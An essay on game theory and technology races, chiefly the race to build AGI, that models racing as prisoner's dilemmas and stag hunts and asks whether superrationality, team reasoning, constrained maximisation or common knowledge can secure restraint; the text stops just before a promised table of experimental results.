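# Can collective rationality or common knowledge stop destructive technology races?

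## The claim and the games that describe a race

A technology race is a rivalry in which being ahead brings an advantage and speed raises the risk of harm, either to the racers or to everyone. Arms races are the familiar case. The race that gets most attention in 2026 is the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people, and then superintelligence, which would be far more capable again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, reports that many people in the United States already take a race with China for granted. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race: a country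 can lose it, the race can lead to war, and humanity can lose control of the resulting AI. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet.

In a multipolar trap, competition among several actors leads to an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Racers are in such a trap if they would all prefer a world in which everyone slowed down, but none of them slows down. Second Renaissance's *Multipolar trap*, an entry in an online lexicon, tentatively traces the term to Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The entry also questions why a new name was needed for what social scientists already called a collective action problem. Alexander's essay adds an account of how the trap develops. Competitors all strive for one thing, and each discovers that it can get more of it by giving up something else it values,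 which in a technology race is caution. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, the others copy them or drop out, and everyone ends up about where they started, but without what they gave up.

One natural thought about such traps is that people fall into them because they do not understand them. The awareness claim builds on this thought. It holds that destructive races would not happen if enough people understood cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement, such as overconfidence) and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide). The claim needs four premises:

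1. Races come from ignorance or bias. The racers misjudge the danger, or they do not see where their joint behaviour leads.
2. Teaching can correct this among the people who decide.
3. Well-informed players prefer restraint, at least if the others restrain.
4. Knowing this of one another is enough for them to act on it.

The last premise concerns what the players know about the technology and about each other. In its strongest form, it requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

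Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, comes close to the awareness claim. She points out that almost nobody eats sand, and that this took no treaty, because eating sand is bad for whoever does it and people are sane enough to notice. If AI is dangerous enough to be a net loss for any particular person who builds it, she argues, then "distribution of good information" could be most of what is needed to stop it, though someone would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values. Her argument depends heavily on that condition. The opposing view is that structural incentives, the rewards and penalties anyone in a racer's position would face, drive races whatever the racers understand. The two views can both be right, because they can apply to different games.

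### A race as a two-player game

In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attended a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The main topic was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. Some people there described the decision to start this process as a prisoner's dilemma, and others disagreed. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) wrote down a small game to find out what determines whether the decision is a prisoner's dilemma.

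Two players each choose to race or to restrain. Racing brings a benefit only to the racer, and we use that benefit as the unit, so it counts as 1. Racing also does expected damage r to each player. (Expected damage is the size of a loss times its probability, so a 10% chance of losing something worth 7.5 units gives r = 3/4.) For now, we assume that damage adds up, so two racers do 2r of damage to each player. The table shows the payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each player, with the row player's payoff first.

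| | Rival races | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player races** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **Player restrains** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the best outcome against a given choice by the rival. A dominant choice is the best reply to everything the rival might do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates equilibrium with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but care more about sitting together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would leave for the other shop alone. Game theory identifies these two equilibria but does not predict which one the friends will end up in.

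In Conitzer's game, a player whose rival races gets 1 − 2r from racing and −r from restraint. If the rival shows restraint, the player gets 1 − r from racing and 0 from restraint. Racing yields 1 − r more than restraint in both cases, so racing is dominant when r is below 1 and restraint is dominant when r is above 1.

Whether the players are happy with the result is a separate question. Joint racing pays each of them 1 − 2r and joint restraint pays 0, so they both prefer joint racing if r is below 1/2 and joint restraint if r is above it. The two boundaries, 1/2 and 1, cut the game into three. Conitzer works through one value of r from each part, and these are the payoffs to one player:

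| Player's choice, rival's choice | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, race | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Race, restrain | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Restrain, race | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Restrain, restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 1/4, both players race and both do better for it, getting 1/2 each instead of 0. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calls games with this payoff ordering Deadlock. Each round of the race game in that paper has the same ordering. Unsafe development gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, and it also gives the two players a higher combined payoff. The game becomes a dilemma only over its whole length, once the accumulated risk from unsafe development can exceed about 13%.

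At r = 3/4, Conitzer's game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, but each gets −1/2 if both race and would get 0 if neither did. A player that races gains 1 but does damage of 3/4 to itself and 3/4 to its rival. It races because it counts only the damage to itself. The same is true for every r between 1/2 and 1, because the damage to the racer, r, is then less than its gain of 1, while the total damage to both players, 2r, is more.

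At r = 3/2, racing hurts the racer more than it helps, even without counting the rival's losses, so restraint is dominant, as in Grace's sand example. Conitzer remarks that most people at the meeting would put r much higher than 3/2.

### When a second racer adds no damage

So far two racers do twice the damage of one. That may be wrong. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends humanity, whoever starts it, or perhaps it never does, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no risk to the first. Both players suffer r if anyone races at all, and joint racing pays 1 − r each. With r = 3/2 the game looks like this:

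| | Rival races | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Player races** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **Player restrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Neither choice is dominant any more. Restraint is better against a rival who restrains (0 against −1/2), but racing is better against a rival who races (−1/2 against −3/2), because the damage happens either way and the racer at least gets the benefit. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both equilibria. A game with this structure is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but are tempted to hunt hares alone.

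Conitzer prefers a different story, in which two tenants who like candles share a house whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. Neither would ever light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one tenant lights candles every evening, the other can't change whether the house burns down, and may as well enjoy some candles too. Conitzer finds this equilibrium, in which both light candles, crazy, and the best explanation he can offer for anyone ending up in it is habit. For years the candles were tiny and harmless and everyone lit them, but now the shops sell only huge ones. He suspects that AI developers may be in a similar position, each expecting the others to push ahead because they always have.

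The boundaries move as well. The payoff from racing now exceeds the payoff from restraint by 1 against a racing rival, whatever r is, and by 1 − r against a restrained rival, as before. So racing is dominant when r is below 1, and since joint racing then yields more than 0, the players do not regret it. There is no prisoner's dilemma at any value of r. The game is a stag hunt for every r above 1. Even at r = 100, a player who is sure that the other will race does better by racing.

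Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between his two extremes. It is easy to work out a case in the middle. If a second racer adds half as much damage as the first, joint racing pays 1 − 3r/2, and against a racing rival racing is ahead by 1 − r/2. All four kinds of game then appear as r grows:

| | Damage adds up | Second racer adds half | Second racer adds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint racing is good for both | r below 1/2 | r below 2/3 | r below 1 |
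| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | never |
| Stag hunt | never | 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
| Restraint is dominant | r above 1 | r above 2 | never |

### The cost of falling behind

Nobody in Conitzer's game loses anything by coming second, though most people would consider avoiding such a loss the whole point of a race. He sets the value of a rival's success at 0 and notes that one could argue for a positive or a negative number. If a rival's success hurts a player equally whether or not that player raced, the best replies stay the same, but they can change if it hurts only a player who held back. For example, if damage adds up, r = 3/2, and a player who restrains while the other races loses 1 more, then racing against a racing rival still yields −2 but restraint now yields −5/2. Restraint is therefore no longer dominant, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

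Grace built this loss into her games from the start. In her arms race, which is a prisoner's dilemma, weapons cost 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more of them takes 10 units from the other. In what she calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything. Both players lose their 10 units and a builder loses 1 more, so building is a mistake whatever the other player does. Her third game mixes the two, with a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds, and each player wants to do whatever the other does. With her payoffs, the mixed game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of doom is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody has a reason to build. Grace warns that the payoffs are made up, so the percentages are not estimates of anything, and only the order of the games carries over.

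Roussel and colleagues get a similar order from a more detailed model of two states. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control. The result depends most on how bad that catastrophe would be relative to a safe win, whose value is set at 1. For two equally capable states, with a winner-take-all prize and the lowest level of technological uncertainty in the paper's plots, their formulas make racing dominant if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, and above that each would pause even if the other raced. If one state has a lead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard races for a small chance of overtaking it, even when both agree completely about the danger.

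### What learning the danger can change

This matters for the awareness claim because players act on the r they believe in. Two players who think r is 1/4 will race and expect to be pleased with the result. Suppose they then learn the true value of r.

If damage adds up and the truth is 3/2, the lesson ends the race. Each player stops for its own sake, without a treaty or trust in the other, so the premise about what the players know of one another is not needed. If the truth is 3/4, they find out that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They now agree that joint restraint would be better, but each would still rather race if the other restrained, so the lesson gives them no reason to stop. The premise that well-informed players prefer restraint if others restrain is false in this game. If the truth is 3/2 but a second racer adds no damage, the lesson turns a game in which racing was dominant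 into a stag hunt. Restraint becomes possible, but whether it happens depends on what each player expects of the other, so the last premise of the awareness claim is needed here.

Learning can also cause a race. Two players who restrain themselves because they believe r is 3/2 will start racing if they find out that it is 3/4.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) explains why the behavior of companies and governments doesn't show which game the AI race is. People race because they believe racing is in their interest, but they may be wrong. Grace gives the example of a room full of champions playing chess, which is not a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. She also describes cities that each struggle to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

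Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The usual case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. They reply that a rival might go to war to prevent a system that powerful, and that losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the state that built it, so the danger grows with the advantage. I think this is a good reply to anyone who considers only the advantage, but it does not settle the value of r, which depends on how fast the danger grows compared with the advantage. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

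Nobody knows the value of r, and real players may disagree about it. Roussel and colleagues justify their figure of 15% by citing a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but many did not. At the FAR.AI meeting, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members had different scenarios in mind, and that people do not yet understand the risks well enough to call the process safe.

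Better evidence would narrow some of this disagreement, but r also depends on what a player values. It compares damage with benefit, so two people who agree on every probability can still differ about r if one cares more about the prize. It also includes only the damage that the player itself minds. Two companies that count only their own losses might correctly put r at 1/4 while their race does terrible harm to people who are not players, and they would find no mistake in their reasoning by studying game theory.

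Disagreement does the most harm when a second racer adds no damage. Suppose one player believes r is 3/2 and the other believes it is 3/4. The optimist races whatever the other player does. The worried player knows this, expects the damage to come anyway, and does better by racing too. If each racer adds damage, only the optimist races. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states decide based on perceived rather than actual cost, but they give both states the same cost in their model and leave differing beliefs to future work.

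## What collective rationality would require

Suppose both players in Conitzer's game know that r is 3/4 and have nothing left to learn about the danger. They then face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0 if both hold back and −1/2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 1/4 and its rival gets −3/4. Racing is each player's best reply whatever the other does, so people who expect rational players to hold back must mean something else by "rational". Usually they mean collective rationality, which is doing one's part in the best joint outcome. Philosophers and game theorists have worked out several versions of this idea, which differ about when a player should hold back.

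### Best reply

On the standard view, a rational player chooses its best reply, so both players race. Tilley (1994), in *Accounting for the “Tragedy” in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describes the tragedy of the game as one in which fully informed, rational players end up with an outcome they both like less than another possible outcome. This is awkward for the claim that awareness can stop a race.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a theory about how to act "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. The theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself is self-defeating in this way in a prisoner's dilemma.

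Parfit thinks the self-interest theory does not refute itself. Each player does better by racing than he would have done by holding back, and is harmed by the other player's racing. The theory is about what is rational for individuals and is not meant as a code for groups. But if self-interested people had to choose a code to teach in schools, Parfit argues, it would be in their interest to vote for some version of morality. So a course in game theory that taught only best replies would not stop this race, and the racers would have reason to wish that everyone had been taught something else.

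Parfit also thinks true two-player dilemmas are rare, because players can usually respond to what the other did. He thinks secret weapons research in the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union may have been a true dilemma, but he doubts that production and deployment were, since each side could see what the other was doing.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues that rational players should cooperate even if they play only once and cannot communicate. In his example, two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If a symmetric prisoner's dilemma also has a single rational answer, all rational players will find it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each player prefers that all cooperate, so cooperation must be the rational choice. Hofstadter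 calls players superrational if they rely on one another to be rational, and to rely on one another in turn, and so on. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, he never published a full theory, but his examples suggest that a player in a symmetric game should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy.

The likeness does not have to be perfect. Let q be the probability that the rival makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. If you restrain, you get 0 with probability q and −3/4 otherwise. If you race, you get −1/2 with probability q and 1/4 otherwise. The expected payoffs are:

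- restraint: −(3/4)(1 − q)
- racing: −(1/2)q + (1/4)(1 − q)

Restraint is the better choice when q is above 2/3. For other values of r the threshold is 1/(2r), which falls from near certainty of a match when r is close to 1/2, the bottom of the dilemma's range, to just over 1/2 when r is close to 1, the top.

Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it brings about, reject this calculation because your choice does not change what the rival does. Racing gives you 1/4 more whatever the probability that the rival shows restraint, so q is irrelevant. Sidney Nagel, a friend on whom Hofstadter tried out the dilemma, defected because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Hofstadter agrees that it has no effect, but he thinks that a player who changes his mind about the dilemma should also change his prediction of what the others will choose. Similarly, a child who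 corrects a mistake in her division should revise her guess about what the other children wrote, even though their answers are already in sealed envelopes.

The disagreement is about whether you have a reason to take an action if taking it would be good news about somebody else. Even if Hofstadter is right that you do, a high rate of matching choices is not enough to justify restraint. If two companies each race 90% of the time, for unrelated reasons, they make the same choice 82% of the time. That is well above 2/3, but neither company's choice is evidence about the other's. The case for restraint depends on how much more likely your rival is to restrain if you restrain than if you race. At r = 3/4, the difference between those two probabilities has to be more than one third.

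Hofstadter tested his idea on twenty friends, and most of them defected. As he described in a June 1983 column, he sent them a letter that said they were all very bright and asked each to choose once, without discussion, whether to cooperate or defect against all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator took $5 and left the cooperator nothing. Everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated. Instead, fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the six did not cooperate for Hofstadter's reason. One flipped a coin, one did not want to go on record as a defector, and the philosopher Dan Dennett said, more or less, that he would rather be cheated than cheat.

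Hofstadter's twenty friends did not reason alike about the same letter, so it is hard to see why rival companies or states would. Hofstadter thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were nearly interchangeable and merely failed to see it. But his argument requires a symmetric game, and a race with a leader and a laggard is not symmetric. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader may prefer to pause while the laggard prefers to race, so two identical reasoners in those positions would choose differently. Reasoning alike also doesn't favour restraint by itself, since two players who are both committed to making the best reply to the other's choice reason identically and both race.

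### Team reasoning

Best-reply reasoning, in which each person asks what to do given what the other will do, can fail to give a definite answer even when people are unselfish and want exactly the same thing. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, gives the example of two footballers on the same team. One is about to pass, the other is about to run, and they have no time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they go different ways. Before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. The first player asks why he should, since going right is good only if his teammate goes right too, and the coach has given the teammate no better reason than he gave the first player.

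Team reasoning replaces the question "What should I do?" with "What should we do?" Gold (2014) explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that a team reasoner works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her part of it. Her part is restraint both in the race with r = 3/4 and in a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, best replies don't determine which equilibrium the hunters will play, even if it is common knowledge that both are rational. The economist Dekel asks how the players could know which equilibrium is right if game theorists don't.

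Gold compares two versions of the theory, which differ when a player is unsure of the other. In Michael Bacharach's version, thinking as "we" happens to a player without her choosing it. She also has some sense of how likely it is to happen to her rival, and she does what is best for the group in expectation, assuming that a rival who does not think as "we" will race. Her choice depends on how the group values an outcome in which one member exploits the other. If the group's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, joint restraint is worth 0, a single racer −1/4 and two racers −1/2. One racer is better than two, so she holds back however unlikely her rival is to do the same. If the group's payoff is instead that of its worst-off member, a single racer is worth −3/4, which is worse than two racers, and under Gold's formula she should hold back only if her rival is more than 50% likely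 to think as "we".

Sugden's version doesn't allow for such sacrifices. He wants to explain how people cooperate for mutual advantage, so his team reasoner holds back only if she has reason to believe that the others see themselves as members of the group and will act on the same reasoning. Public commitments or long experience of how people behave could give her that assurance. But assurance alone is not enough, because she also has to endorse this way of reasoning.

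### Constrained maximisation

Racing companies may not think of themselves as a team, and the philosopher David Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation, from his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), does not require them to. As Sugden explains, each player looks after its own interests but considers what all of them would have agreed to if they had bargained rationally and could bind themselves. A constrained maximiser then does its part of that agreement if it is assured that the others will do theirs.

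Gauthier defends this on grounds of self-interest. He argues that if you could choose what kind of chooser to be, you would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because you could then cooperate with others of the same kind. Sugden points out that this is true only if players are "translucent", meaning that they can tell one another's dispositions accurately enough.

Constrained maximisers must identify each other more accurately when they are rarer. Suppose that r = 3/4, and that half of all possible rivals are constrained maximisers and the rest always race. When two constrained maximisers meet, they either recognise each other and restrain, or fail to and race. Sometimes a constrained maximiser mistakes an ordinary racer for another constrained maximiser, restrains, and gets −3/4. Being a constrained maximiser is then worthwhile only if the chance of mutual recognition is more than twice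 the chance of this mistake. If only one rival in ten is a constrained maximiser, it must be more than six times the chance. The disposition is therefore least rewarding when it is rare, which is a problem for whoever would have to adopt it first.

Some critics, including the economist Ken Binmore, have called Gauthier's theory inconsistent with the basic logic of game theory. The objection is strongest if payoffs record what a player would choose, all things considered. Then someone who holds back in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma has shown only that his payoffs were recorded incorrectly and he was playing a different game. Sugden replies that payoffs can instead record what a player would choose when no other rational player is involved, which leaves open what it is rational to do in a game. The dispute matters little for a race, because a company that stops at r = 3/4 either reasons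 differently from a best replier or values different things. Teaching a company about the payoffs would not change how it reasons or what it values.

### A rival who does not share the reasoning

Each of these theories recommends restraint when both players hold it. The table shows what each recommends, again at r = 3/4, when the player knows that the rival will race regardless.

| Way of reasoning | Rival shares it | Rival will race regardless |
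|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Race | Race |
| Superrationality | Restrain | Race |
| Team reasoning (Bacharach) | Restrain | Restrain if the group counts average payoffs, race if it counts only the worst-off |
| Team reasoning (Sugden) | Restrain | Race |
| Constrained maximisation | Restrain | Race |

Under most of the theories, players avoid exploitation by giving up restraint when the other player doesn't share it, so one player who insists on racing makes both race. The exception is Bacharach's player with average payoffs, who still holds back and gets −3/4 while the rival gets 1/4. If Alexander is right about how traps develop, companies that reason this way will not stay in the race for long.

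Merely suspecting that someone else will race can be enough to make people race. Hofstadter describes a game devised by Bob Wolf, in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. This is a stag hunt with many players, and refraining is the better bet as long as each of the others is less than about 11% likely to push. Hofstadter imagines a player who worries that somebody might waver, notices that this worry has made her waver too, realises that everyone else is probably going through the same thing, and pushes. He calls this "reverberant doubt", and suspects that very clever people would fall into it faster than "amiable slowpokes". This is only a thought experiment, but it counts against the idea that better reasoners are always safer to deal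 with.

With three or more players, an outsider does not always ruin things for the rest. Suppose that r is 3/4, damage adds up, and one of three companies will race whatever happens. That costs the other two 3/4 each. If they also race, each gets −5/4, and if they both hold back, each gets −3/4. They are still in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and can still gain by reasoning as a team of two. (Bacharach has a name for teams that know some members won't do their part and make the best of it: restricted team reasoning.)

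The result is different if extra racers add no damage, as in Conitzer's story about the candles. With r = 3/2, the two companies get −3/2 each if they hold back and −1/2 each if they race. Racing is now their best joint choice, so even two perfect team reasoners would race because of one outsider. The importance of universal agreement therefore depends on whether a second or third project makes a catastrophe more likely.

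### Changing the situation or changing the people

Parfit divides the ways out of a prisoner's dilemma into political and psychological ones. Political solutions change the situation, either by making the selfish choice impossible or by using rewards and penalties to make the cooperative choice better for each player. At r = 3/4, a penalty of just over 1/4 on racing would be enough, because a player gains only 1/4 by racing.

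Psychological solutions change the players. Parfit is most interested in the moral ones, because they could work in any dilemma. People might become trustworthy, so that each can promise to hold back if the others promise too. They might come to dislike free-riding, or start doing only what they could rationally want everyone to do. Or they might become more altruistic. In the race with r = 3/4, moderate altruism would be enough. A player who races gains 1/4 and the rival loses 3/4, so a player will hold back if it gives the rival's loss more than a third as much weight as its own gain.

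Parfit thinks that moral solutions are often better than political ones, partly because nobody has to enforce them, but that situations are easier to change than people. However, somebody has to bring a political solution about. Everyone benefits from a good rule whether or not they helped to get it passed, so campaigning for the rule is itself a dilemma.

Parfit comes close to the awareness claim when he writes that in a well-organised democracy, it may be enough for people to widely understand the original dilemma, because they can then vote for a solution. This seems to me the most believable form of the claim, and it explains why understanding might stop one race and not another. Companies within one democracy are subject to a government that can act on what voters understand, but rival states have no such government over them. Parfit's example of this difficulty is the spread of nuclear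 weapons. He thinks the problem is worst where a ruling group opposes the solution.

### Picking the same agreement

Players who all want an agreement still have to settle on the same one. This problem doesn't appear in the race game because the game has only one outcome in which everyone shows restraint. In practice, a slowdown could begin at different times, and the leader would prefer it to begin today rather than after the others have caught up.

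In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges uses the Cuban missile crisis to argue that intelligence does not remove this difficulty. Both governments would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came to the brink of it. Torges, whose main concern is bargaining between future AI systems, claims that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding war.

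One reason is that there may be several good agreements. Torges gives the example of two friends choosing between concerts. The Stravinsky concert gives them more enjoyment in total and the Bach concert divides it more equally, so two sensible rules for choosing lead to different choices. Similarly, a state negotiating over territory and weapons might have committed itself to refusing unfair offers so that nobody can exploit it. It might then refuse an offer that its rival considers fair, even though war will follow.

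The other reason is that the two sides may start with different priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence. For example, one leader may think his threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. Many priors are reasonable, and no rule of individual rationality picks out one of them. Evidence may not settle the disagreement, because a rival's past actions are usually consistent with more than one prediction of what it will do next.

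If the two leaders tried to agree first on a rule for choosing, they would have to bargain over the rule, because any rule favours one of them, and then over how to choose the rule. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He thinks reasonable agents might work out what a fair bargain requires and accept something they can both live with, but that nothing guarantees this.

Theories of collective rationality mostly assume away the problem of choosing among several joint plans. The result that Gold reports for team reasoning requires a single combination of actions that is best for the group. Sugden notes that a rational bargain of Gauthier's kind may be compatible with more than one joint strategy, but assumes for simplicity that it isn't. People often coordinate without a theory by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are options that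 stand out for reasons that need not affect anyone's payoff. In an example of Gauthier's set in 1910, a traveller and the friend who is to meet her realise too late that two trains from Leicester reach different London stations at the same minute. They can still meet if both pick the line that carries more passengers. Unlike the two friends, who don't care which station they meet at, racers would care a great deal about which joint plan they followed.

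Torges's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the awareness claim. He thinks today's AI developers are better placed to reach an agreement than wiser successors would be, because they can't tell who would gain from which arrangement and so have less to fight over. He also expects loss aversion and insensitivity to scale to help, since they make people care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning a larger share. Both are the kind of bias that, according to the awareness claim, people should unlearn.

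## What common knowledge can and cannot do

Under most theories of collective rationality, a player should hold back only if she expects her rival to hold back too. In a stag hunt, the same is true for an ordinary player who chooses her best reply to what she expects her rival to do. The last premise of the awareness claim is that players who know enough about one another will expect restraint from each other and act on that expectation. Whether this is true depends on which game they are playing and on what each knows about the other's knowledge.

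### Mutual and common knowledge

Suppose every student in a class has heard that the teacher will be late. In this example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the students have mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact. But each student may think that nobody else does. If one of them says aloud that the teacher will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge.

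An announcement can change what people do even if it contains nothing new to any of them. Imagine that two women at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. Both women already knew that someone was messy. At the first ring neither moves, because each thinks the other may be the only messy one. But if the other had seen a clean face, she would have wiped her own at the first ring. Each woman therefore works out that her own face must be messy, and both wipe at the second ring. Without the announcement neither would have wiped her face, because neither knew that the other knew someone was messy.

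The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). He had to explain how people could have it when nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs. He argued that common knowledge rests on something public, such as an announcement that everyone hears. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe its content and to believe that everyone heard it. If the listeners know that they share background information and standards of reasoning, each can work out any further level of belief about the others' beliefs when she needs it. Lewis later thought "knowledge" was an unfortunate word for this, because beliefs formed this way may be false.

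The game theorist Robert Aumann gave a more mathematical definition in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It starts with the actual situation and adds every situation that some player cannot rule out. It then adds every situation that some player could not rule out if one of those were actual, and continues until none are left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in all these situations. Aumann used this definition to prove that if two people have the same priors, and the probabilities they now give to some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. So if two leaders keep openly disagreeing about the chance of an AI catastrophe, either they started with different priors, as Torges expects, or at least one of them is not updating as probability theory requires.

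### Generals and e-mails

Two generals on opposite sides of an enemy will win if they attack together, but either one will be routed if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may catch. The first general sends word that he will attack at dawn. He doesn't know whether the message has arrived, so he won't attack without a reply. The second general replies, but now he doesn't know whether his reply has arrived, and if it hasn't, the first general will stay in camp. If the first general confirms the reply, he doesn't know whether his confirmation has arrived, and without it the second general will stay in camp.

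This is the coordinated attack problem, and no number of messages solves it. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a short proof, using two hikers in place of the generals. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough to make it safe to go ahead, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last message doesn't know that it arrived. It may have been lost, and then too few messages got through to make going ahead safe. So he won't go ahead, which contradicts the assumption.

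The proof is about certainty, and a real general might settle for a 99% chance. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that the problem can remain even for players who only want to maximize their expected payoff. To adapt the game to a technology race, suppose that a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If it is safe, r is 1/4 and racing is dominant. If it is dangerous, r is 3/2 and a second racer adds no damage, so the players are in a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, racing yields −1/2, while restraint yields 0 if the rival also restrains and −3/2 if the rival races. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the rival is more than 2/3 likely to restrain.

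Only company A finds out whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, A's computer automatically sends a warning to company B, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each company sees how many messages its own computer has sent and then decides what to do:

1. If A learns that the technology is safe, it races.
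2. If B hears nothing, the technology is almost certainly safe and A is racing, so B races.
3. Suppose A sends a warning and gets no reply. Either the warning got lost or B's confirmation did. The warning is slightly more likely to be the lost message, because a confirmation can get lost only if the warning arrived. So B has probably heard nothing and is racing. A's confidence that B will restrain is below 1/2, and it needs to be above 2/3, so A races.
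4. Suppose B gets the warning, confirms it and hears nothing more. Its confirmation probably got lost, so A is probably in the position described in step 3 and racing. B races too.

The same reasoning applies however long the exchange lasts. On average the computers send about a hundred messages before one gets lost. By then each company knows the technology is dangerous, knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but both still race.

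Whether Rubinstein's problem arises depends on how much confidence restraint requires. Restraint is the better choice when the rival's probability of restraint is above 1/r. A player who gets no answer to its last message can put the chance that it arrived at no more than 1/2. That is too low at r = 3/2, where the threshold is 2/3, but at r = 3 the threshold is only 1/3. The companies can then have an equilibrium in which each stops as soon as it hears of the danger, even if A never gets a reply. In this race, the problem disappears once r is above 2 and messages are reliable enough.

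Another solution is to change who sends the messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. With the payoffs above, suppose the mediator warns each company separately, and each warning is equally likely to be lost. A company that receives a warning can be fairly sure that the other did too, and it should restrain as long as fewer than one warning in three is lost. Even with an unreliable connection, the mediator therefore does better than two companies that confirm each other's e-mails over a very reliable one.

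With more than two players, it matters whether they all meet at once. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to players who meet publicly but never as one full group. AI companies and governments that talk only in overlapping groups could have the same problem.

### What people do with public news

Rubinstein's players follow the argument to its end, and most people do not. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested how people respond to different levels of knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers at a market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. Working together was worthwhile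 only when the price of hot dogs was high. The researchers varied how participants learned about the price:

- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the player the price, and the player had no idea whether the partner knew it.
- **Shared knowledge:** the player also learned that the partner knew the price. In a deeper version, the player learned that the partner knew that the player knew it.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

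Thomas gave rounded results in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), and Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly different ones from a talk by Steven Pinker, another of the researchers. This is the share of participants who tried to work together:

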